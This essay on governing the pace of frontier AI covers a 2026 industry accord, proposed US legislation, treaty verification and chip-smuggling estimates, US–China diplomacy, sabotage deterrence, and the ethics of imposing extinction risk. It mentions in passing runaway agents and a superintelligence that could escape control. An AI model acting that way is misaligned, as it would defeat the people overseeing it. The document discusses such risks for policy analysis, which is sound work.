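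Signatories agree to four layers of control. They monitor their models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. A company can therefore choose who examines it, and two companies can pass while meeting different standards.

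The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply, as long as its monitoring kept working. The accord has no penalty for a breach, although regulators can sometimes act against a firm that misleads the public about its conduct.

On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead.

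### National law

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pledge. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an outline for American legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* sets out its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they sell a model, and also before they train it or use it internally.
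- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.
- Regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were too weak.

The waiting period is the most concrete speed limit of the five. Suppose a company needs *G* days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and the law adds a wait of *W* days. Each generation then takes (*G* + *W*)/*G* times as long.

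| Days to build each model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8% longer | 33% longer | 50% longer |
| 90 | 16% longer | 67% longer | 100% longer |
| 30 | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

These figures are upper limits, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. But they show that the rule suits its purpose, because it has little effect while research is slow and a large effect once AI speeds it up. Even if AI could design its successor overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted as an experiment would allow 26.

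The company also delayed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continued, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had released two frontier models the same month. Amodei did not expect voluntary steps to be enough. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

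Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal on the same day. They suggested shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A legislature would first have to decide how to measure that gap, whereas a waiting period requires only dates and an honest record of what each model did, which evaluators inside the company could check.

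No law of this kind was in force in early December, when Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios story, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Legislation was always likely to be slower than the technology. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

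The 3 November midterms may help, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Some want to go much further than Amodei. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers.

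Amodei's own law would not satisfy someone like Ansari. It would make American builders more careful and somewhat slower, but it would not stop them from building, and a Chinese company with no American business could ignore it. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

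### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Regulation often suits large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would shape the rules to their own advantage. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models could not. Hanley and Rao (2026) make a related charge in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They think firms can hold safety talks under other arrangements.

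Lawmakers could largely answer Sacks by applying the rules only above a high threshold of capability or computing power. A start-up adapting a small model would then face none of the costs. But the threshold would also exempt some models that worry safety advocates, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

The antitrust objection is stronger against private agreements than against public regulation. Leading firms that agreed among themselves on the pace of AI development could use safety as an excuse to delay products or shut out a competitor. They would not need a general exemption from antitrust law if a public regulator set the pace, though they may still lobby the regulator.

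Parts of Amodei's proposal are also odd choices for a company seeking protection. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports both positions, but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Sacks thinks the plan would burden the industry too much, whereas Mowshowitz worries that a company can set an example of responsible behaviour and still be racing to superintelligence.

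A self-interested motive doesn't make a warning false. Anthropic may profit from rules that also reduce the danger, so the rules should be judged by their effects.

### Treaties and verification

A treaty can bind builders in several countries, but each side will want proof that the others are keeping it. Such proof is hard to get because, as Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning things that would help their own country win a war. AI data centres are especially awkward to inspect because the same machines may hold commercial secrets, military work and personal data.

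In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider it difficult but achievable for distrustful rivals to verify each other's large-scale AI work, if governments invest in tools that don't yet exist in a form both sides would trust. Possible checks include features built into chips, separate devices that monitor a data centre's power or network traffic, staff interviews by inspectors, and protection for whistleblowers. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, because a cheat would have to fake them all consistently.

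In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described how inspectors might check training without reading everything. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. The company would later explain how it had trained the model, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they got the recorded result.

Random checks can catch fairly small violations. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of the records false, 100 checks find one 63% of the time and 300 checks find one 95% of the time. But random checks work only for chips that inspectors know about.

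*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence but keeps existing AI services available.

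Under the draft, members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. A technical body set up by the coalition would inspect these sites. Governments would use their intelligence services to look for undeclared sites, and could demand an inspection of a suspicious place.

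How quickly inspectors must act depends on how many chips a violator has hidden. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Hidden H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach the treaty limit | Time to match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 megawatts | 5 years | 99 years |
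| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 6 days |

The limit is sixteen chips because so few are of little use to a cheat. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be a serious problem. Inspectors would have to find it before it started work or within weeks afterward, but it would draw 14 megawatts, which is plausible for an ordinary factory. A cluster of 100,000 would be much easier to notice. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a cheat would need fewer of them.

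The limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what previously took about 2.3 × 10^25. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to build or the treaty harder to verify. Enforcing that ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because researchers can keep an algorithm in a notebook or in their heads.

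After a breach, members could respond in proportion to the danger, with measures ranging from economic restrictions to disabling the offending project by force. They could use the same measures to coerce countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that the political will did not exist.

Negotiating a binding agreement is also slow. The nuclear powers started formal talks on a test ban in 1958 and agreed on a partial one in 1963. Governments worried about the next year or two of AI development would need to reach agreement several times faster, and inspections would be more difficult.

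### The US–China dialogue

The diplomacy of 2026 was far more modest. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue that September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Trump played down any prospect of limits, saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

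*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the visit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue, which was to meet again by November. The two governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the U.S. statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

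Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement would extend that principle to other major operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's state news agency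 quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

Neither country could easily verify that the other was keeping such a promise. Satellite photographs of a missile don't show who or what decides to fire it, and an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds would still technically be involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on the machine under the pressure of war.

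Trump then sounded friendlier to regulation, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). But he also rejected rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. At the same summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

So far, the dialogue has not restrained any builder. A warning channel could still prevent a war if one country mistook the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, and exchanging testing methods could give both countries the same evidence about danger. The dialogue might also become stronger. The two presidents were expected to meet again at a summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

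### Denying chips

The United States can slow Chinese AI developers without their consent by denying them the best chips. It has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. By November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy was the second-tier H200, which required a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

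To enforce such rules, officials must track chips after they are sold. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody knows how many ended up in one place, but even 10,000 would be enough for the hidden cluster that could match GPT-4's training in eight weeks. Poor chip tracking would therefore undermine a treaty as well.

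Amodei supports several bills to tighten controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in 2025 to make exported chips report their approximate location. This would help catch smugglers but would not affect chips that China makes itself. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, denying China chips will remain useful for years. But it also encourages China to close the gap, and Washington would lose its leverage if that happened.

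Chip controls also affect the prospects for an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. So denying chips to China could make it safer for American companies to slow down but leave Chinese companies less inclined to join them. The controls slow China directly, but America will slow down only if it chooses to use its lead for safety. Bessent instead concluded that American laboratories must stay at the frontier as the best defence against Chinese models.

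This rivalry also burdens countries that have no part in it. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Brazilian firm that wants chips to run a hospital's software may therefore need permission when an American competitor in the same city does not.

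### Is the aim to contain China?

Chinese critics treat the slowdown and the chip controls as parts of one policy. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that American firms feared the rapid improvement of Chinese models. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, blamed an American assumption that whoever gets ahead will push the others down.

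Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. His essays say that pacing would let American companies do safety work without giving up the country's lead, and his third step is to hold talks with China while keeping chip export controls in place. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a pace that the United States chose to protect its own lead.

But containment doesn't explain the whole proposal. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the American lead would shrink, which is why Trump and Johnson objected. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but Anthropic delayed its training by at least six weeks, though it kept releasing models. The charge of containment is stronger against a policy of denying chips while American laboratories race, which is closer to Bessent's position than to Amodei's.

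An offer that China could take seriously would probably have to limit American AI developers too, with inspectors from both sides. The US government might also have to relax some chip controls in return for monitoring where the chips go. Amodei has not offered these terms.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a rival refuses every limit, a state can threaten to stop the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would not bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. They want governments to make it more stable by stating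 clearly what would provoke a response and by building data centres away from cities.

Katzke and Futerman used the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race. A policy of deterrence deliberately threatens one. It needs no treaty or consent, and the attack need not be certain to succeed. Suppose a state values success at 1, the status quo at 0.5 and a sabotaged project at −0.2. If *p* is the chance that a rival disables the project in time, starting it has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 0.2*p*, which is worse than the status quo when *p* is above about 42%. If the state valued the status quo at only 0.2, *p* would have to exceed about 67% to deter it. These payoffs are invented, but they suggest that the threat is least effective against states that feel they are already losing.

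The threat works only if rivals detect the project before it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence lets a country wait until an attack has begun, because its surviving weapons can still retaliate. With superintelligence, retaliation might come too late, so rivals would have to act on a guess about how close the project was. They would also struggle to infer its purpose, because a frontier company uses the same kind of data centre to train models for office software as it would for world domination. Attacking the wrong one could start a needless war, and if progress became very fast, rivals might have only weeks to decide.

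States could reduce *p* by hiding their projects, spreading them over many sites or protecting them better, which would make sabotage less reliable and a treaty harder to verify. Deterrence also leaves much AI development unchecked, because states would tolerate gradual progress that threatened nobody's survival. Even a sudden jump might happen by accident inside a company whose government was not seeking dominance. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

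### Coalitions of countries that do not build

Few countries could carry out a threat of sabotage, but some supply things that AI builders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, South Korean firms lead in making the memory used with them, and Japan supplies important chemicals and equipment. If these countries acted together, they could restrict builders in both the United States and China.

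Amadori, Alfour and colleagues developed a plan along these lines in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would agree not to build superintelligence, submit to verification and restrict trade with states that kept developing it. Each new member would make exclusion more damaging, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which gave reluctant countries a reason to sign, and eventually every country in the United Nations did. But manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell instead. Superintelligence has no comparable substitute, except perhaps narrower AI systems, which may not satisfy builders who expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or power.

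A coalition would also face retaliation. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, as does the Netherlands through NATO. ASML's machines contain American technology, which helped Washington persuade the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. A president who believes that winning the AI race is decisive could threaten an ally with tariffs or the loss of protection. If only some suppliers took part, the others could take their customers.

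Britain may be better placed to start a coalition than to enforce one. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan. The principle is easy to agree on because it doesn't specify who decides when control is at risk or what they may do about it. It also lets developers keep building AI as long as they claim to be in control.

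Even a united coalition's pressure would take effect slowly. If its members refused to sell or service chipmaking machines, the supply of new chips would fall over several years. AI builders could stockpile parts as soon as they expected a refusal, and the chips already in their data centres would keep running.

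## Comparing imposed risk with imposed restraint

A moratorium would force builders to give up something they want, while building exposes everyone else to a danger that few have accepted. De Garis treated the two sides' claims as absolutes that nobody could weigh against each other. Philosophers who write about risk ask the narrower questions of when one person may endanger another and what people owe to those whose dangerous activities they forbid.

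### Risk without harm

Suppose a friend loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at you while you sleep and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. You aren't hurt or frightened, but nearly everyone would say your friend wronged you.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) compares several explanations of why imposing risk on people can be wrong. Aaron James thinks people have an interest in controlling the dangers they face. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which takes away safe options even if the person never steps on a trap. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the wrong often lies in domination, or unchecked power over someone else. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, people are dominated when someone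 else can decide how much danger they face and they cannot avoid or contest it.

One example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. A car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father said, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

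Abstainers can make the same complaint about advanced AI without waiting for a disaster, because its builders would have gambled with other people's lives even if superintelligence turned out well. A builder's good intentions don't fully answer the complaint, because abstainers would still depend on those intentions. But on the domination account, builders could also object to an inspectorate that could close any laboratory without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, because it would have unchecked power over them.

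A right against every risk is impossible, though. Anyone who drives to work has some chance of killing a pedestrian. If everyone put at risk had a veto, nobody could drive, fly a plane over a town, or light a stove in a block of flats. Somebody who believes in rights therefore needs a principled way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, a problem McKerlie discusses in *Rights and Risk*.

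Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can understand risk in terms of probability or in terms of what could happen in the normal course of events. If a careful driver kills someone, we look for a special explanation, such as brake failure. If a game of Russian roulette kills someone, no special explanation is necessary, because loaded guns sometimes fire. By the second standard, building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control looks more like roulette, even to someone who thinks disaster is quite unlikely. A builder who had a well-understood method of control could claim to be more like the careful driver.

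### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights and a minimal state, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He answered that people may forbid an activity that is too dangerous, but must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage.

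Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who might have a seizure while driving. Other people may forbid him to drive even if he has never hurt anyone. But driving is an ordinary and important part of life, so they should compensate him, perhaps by paying the extra cost of taxis. They owe no compensation to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers, because the ban doesn't stop him from doing anything important that other people are free to do.

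Building superintelligence falls between these cases. It matters a great deal to the people who do it, but under a general ban nobody else could do it either, and AI companies could still sell their existing products. The companies' claim to compensation for lost profits therefore seems weak. Researchers who had trained for years would have a better claim, which a government could meet by paying them to work on something else.

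Patients waiting for cures may have the most to lose from a ban. Nozick's rule doesn't strictly cover them, because the ban would not forbid them to do anything. But they would suffer much of the harm done by keeping everyone else safe, so the same reasoning suggests they are owed something. Governments that banned superintelligence could spend heavily on medical research, including narrower AI systems for designing drugs. That would be fair to patients as a group, though it would not help anyone who died before the research succeeded.

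Builders might prefer the opposite rule, under which they could take risks and pay for any damage. Nozick objected that people would live in fear of serious harm even if they were sure of being compensated, and that nobody can compensate the dead.

Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger project of justifying a state on the basis of natural rights fails at every step. But a person can accept the compensation rule without accepting Nozick's theory of the state. The rule's main gap is that it sets no threshold for how dangerous an activity must be before others may forbid it.

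### Hansson on fair systems of risk

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. A fair system of risk-taking can outweigh this right if it works to the advantage of the particular person exposed.

Driving roughly meets this condition. Drivers endanger one another, but most people benefit from living in a society with cars, and traffic law limits what each driver may do. A speeding ambulance puts pedestrians at risk to help a patient, but any of those pedestrians may need an ambulance one day.

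Hansson's condition rules out just adding up gains and losses. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that a theory that counts only the total does not distinguish between a man who risks his own life for some advantage and one who risks a stranger's life for the same advantage. Under such a theory, a big enough gain for one person can always justify a loss for another.

The AI race of 2026 does badly on this test. A few companies create a danger that people everywhere bear, and most of those people have no say in the rules and no guaranteed share of the profits. Builders could improve matters by giving abstainers a share of the profits, insuring them against accidents and accepting limits that abstainers help to set.

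But it would be very hard to show that building benefits each person exposed. A man dying of heart failure might gain from a gamble on superintelligence that a healthy teenager should refuse. A ban may protect the teenager while taking away the man's best chance of recovery. Either policy by itself therefore fails Hansson's condition for somebody. The condition is easier to meet when applied to a whole system of rules, because the dying man may have benefited all his life from a general rule against gambling with other people's lives. However, he could reply that past benefits are a poor reason to let him die.

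### Häggström's taxi

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, applies the ethics of risk to AI companies. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

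Häggström compares the taxi driver to OpenAI's Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He acknowledges that nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model, and that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he adds that it could also threaten eight billion people rather than a carful, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk.

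GPT-5 came out that August without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against Häggström, since a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster usually ends without one. He gives an older example of such a gamble. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that the bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead before those in charge knew what is now known, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

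Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the greatest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would protect humanity from other dangers. De Garis's Terrans would put theirs at zero. Häggström doesn't give a number for himself, but he judges the current danger to be in double digits and far above anything he could accept. He notes that Dario Amodei himself put the risk at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview.

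A limit that applies to each model separately lets the total risk grow with every release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. Real releases are not independent, because a harmless model is evidence that similar models are harmless too. But risk still accumulates across companies as well as models, so three firms that each keep to a private limit may together exceed the limit that any of them would accept for the whole industry.

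In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes a much stricter standard than Aaronson's. He calculates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that could threaten the human species. More generally, he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Hansson gives an example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). After checking a revolver, he may say he knows it is empty, but if somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no.

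This supports Häggström's view that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, instead of critics having to show that the systems are dangerous. It doesn't show that stopping is right, because refusing to let someone fire an empty revolver does no harm, while stopping AI development may also have terrible consequences.

### The case for the builders

Builders can appeal to liberty and to the people AI might save. Liberal societies usually expect those who want to forbid something to justify the prohibition. A researcher who trains a model may have harmed nobody, yet an effective ban would make the work a crime because of what it might lead to. The ban would certainly stop the builder's project, while the danger to abstainers is uncertain. Enforcement would also burden people who threaten nobody, such as an academic barred from publishing an algorithm or a small company required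 to register its chips.

The appeal to liberty is strong when people risk only themselves, but much weaker when they endanger others who object. If Cosmists could run their experiment on a distant planet, stopping them would be hard to justify. But freedom of research has never included freedom to release a dangerous virus in a city, and the same limit would apply to building a superintelligence that could escape.

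The case based on saving lives does not have this weakness, because it concerns the interests of abstainers as well as builders. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many of those people would die because of a delay. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die anyway.

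Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, their yearly risk of death would fall permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

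(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

These limits are far above any Faust parameter most people would name, partly because the calculation treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient agrees to the risk of an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence imposes its risk on everyone, including those who have refused.

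### What a year of delay must achieve

Most proposals would delay superintelligence instead of giving it up forever, so the number of people who would die during a delay is usually more relevant than Bostrom's 97%. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose a successful superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, a failed one would kill everyone, and only people alive today count. Then 0.75% of them would die during a one-year delay. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

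More exactly, let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *p* the chance of extinction from launching now, and *d* the delay in years. The reduction in extinction risk that breaks even is

(1 − *p*) × ((1 − *m*)^(−*d*) − 1).

If *p* is 10%, a one-year delay has to reduce it by 0.68 percentage points, slightly less than 0.75 because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. A five-year moratorium would have to reduce the risk from 10% to about 6.5%. If the risk were below about 3.7%, more people would die during the five years of waiting than even perfect safety could save. A delay of seven weeks, the median time a leading model has stayed ahead, would need to reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a point.

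Whether a delay can achieve this depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay then cuts the risk by one percentage point, and waiting remains worthwhile for about four years. If research removes only a twentieth each year, the first year cuts the risk by half a point, which is too little to justify even one year of waiting.

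The required reduction is very sensitive to the other assumptions. The table is for a one-year delay, with a low initial risk in every row except the third.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base case | 0.75 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| The initial risk of extinction is 50% | 0.38 |
| AI gives the people it saves only 10 more years, while extinction costs people 40 on average | 0.19 |
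| AI saves nobody but makes everyone's remaining 40 years twice as good | 1.3 |
| AI also removes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.85 |
| 10^16 future people count equally | 0.0000006 |

Some of these changes favour builders. The fifth row matters most for poor people, because it shows that delay can harm them even if AI prevents no deaths. A person who would escape hunger or hard labour loses a year of better life for every year of waiting. But new wealth, like medicine, reaches poor people only if somebody shares it with them. Several million of the 60 million deaths each year are of young children, many from illnesses that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so superintelligence would not be the only way to save them.

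Counting future generations changes the answer most. Häggström quotes Bostrom's earlier, fairly cautious estimate that 10^16 people may yet live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies a year's delay. But if other causes carry a 0.1% annual chance of extinction that AI would remove, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, even on this view.

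In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The same model suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This matters because the people who decide when to launch AGI may be thinking of their own lives.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In his fuller models, Bostrom also treats the choice as one of timing, weighing the deaths during a delay against the progress safety researchers make. In his first timing model, the best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and about nine years if the initial risk is 50% and falls at the same rate.

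The recommendations can change completely with people's preferences. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a case where the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress. It finds that people should launch at once if they value all years of life equally, but never if they discount future years by 3% a year. If they discount the future but expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should launch at once.

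One of Bostrom's assumptions also makes short delays look much too expensive. Because people have an average of 40 years left, he sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5%. That is reasonable for comparing a launch with never launching. But most people are not close to death, so only about 0.75% of the world's population actually dies in a given year. Putting this rate into his formula gives quite different delays for an initial risk of 20%:

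| Yearly fall in extinction risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

In the second row, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19% with Bostrom's rate and about 6% with the actual death rate. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, so 11 years is a little too long. Even so, a model that counts only living people and assumes they could live 1,400 years can support a pause of several years.

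Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into two stages. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system that is ready to launch, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, which competing companies might find difficult. The incidents of 2026 also showed that a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

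Bostrom also says that people would disagree about timing because their interests differ. In the break-even calculation, someone with a 10% chance of dying within a year should accept a one-year delay only if it cuts extinction risk by about 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 0.07%, needs a cut of only 0.07 points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Old people may still prefer caution for their grandchildren's sake, although he points out that young people also care about parents with little time left.

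In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that it describes what people want, because he thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He complains that the main analysis leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom had emphasized for most of his career.

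Bostrom had already said that he was considering only one moral perspective and that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström considers this too easy a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers might act on. His criticism about consent is stronger. Even if Bostrom calculated everyone's interests correctly, that wouldn't justify imposing the risk without their consent, just as a doctor may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation is likely to help.

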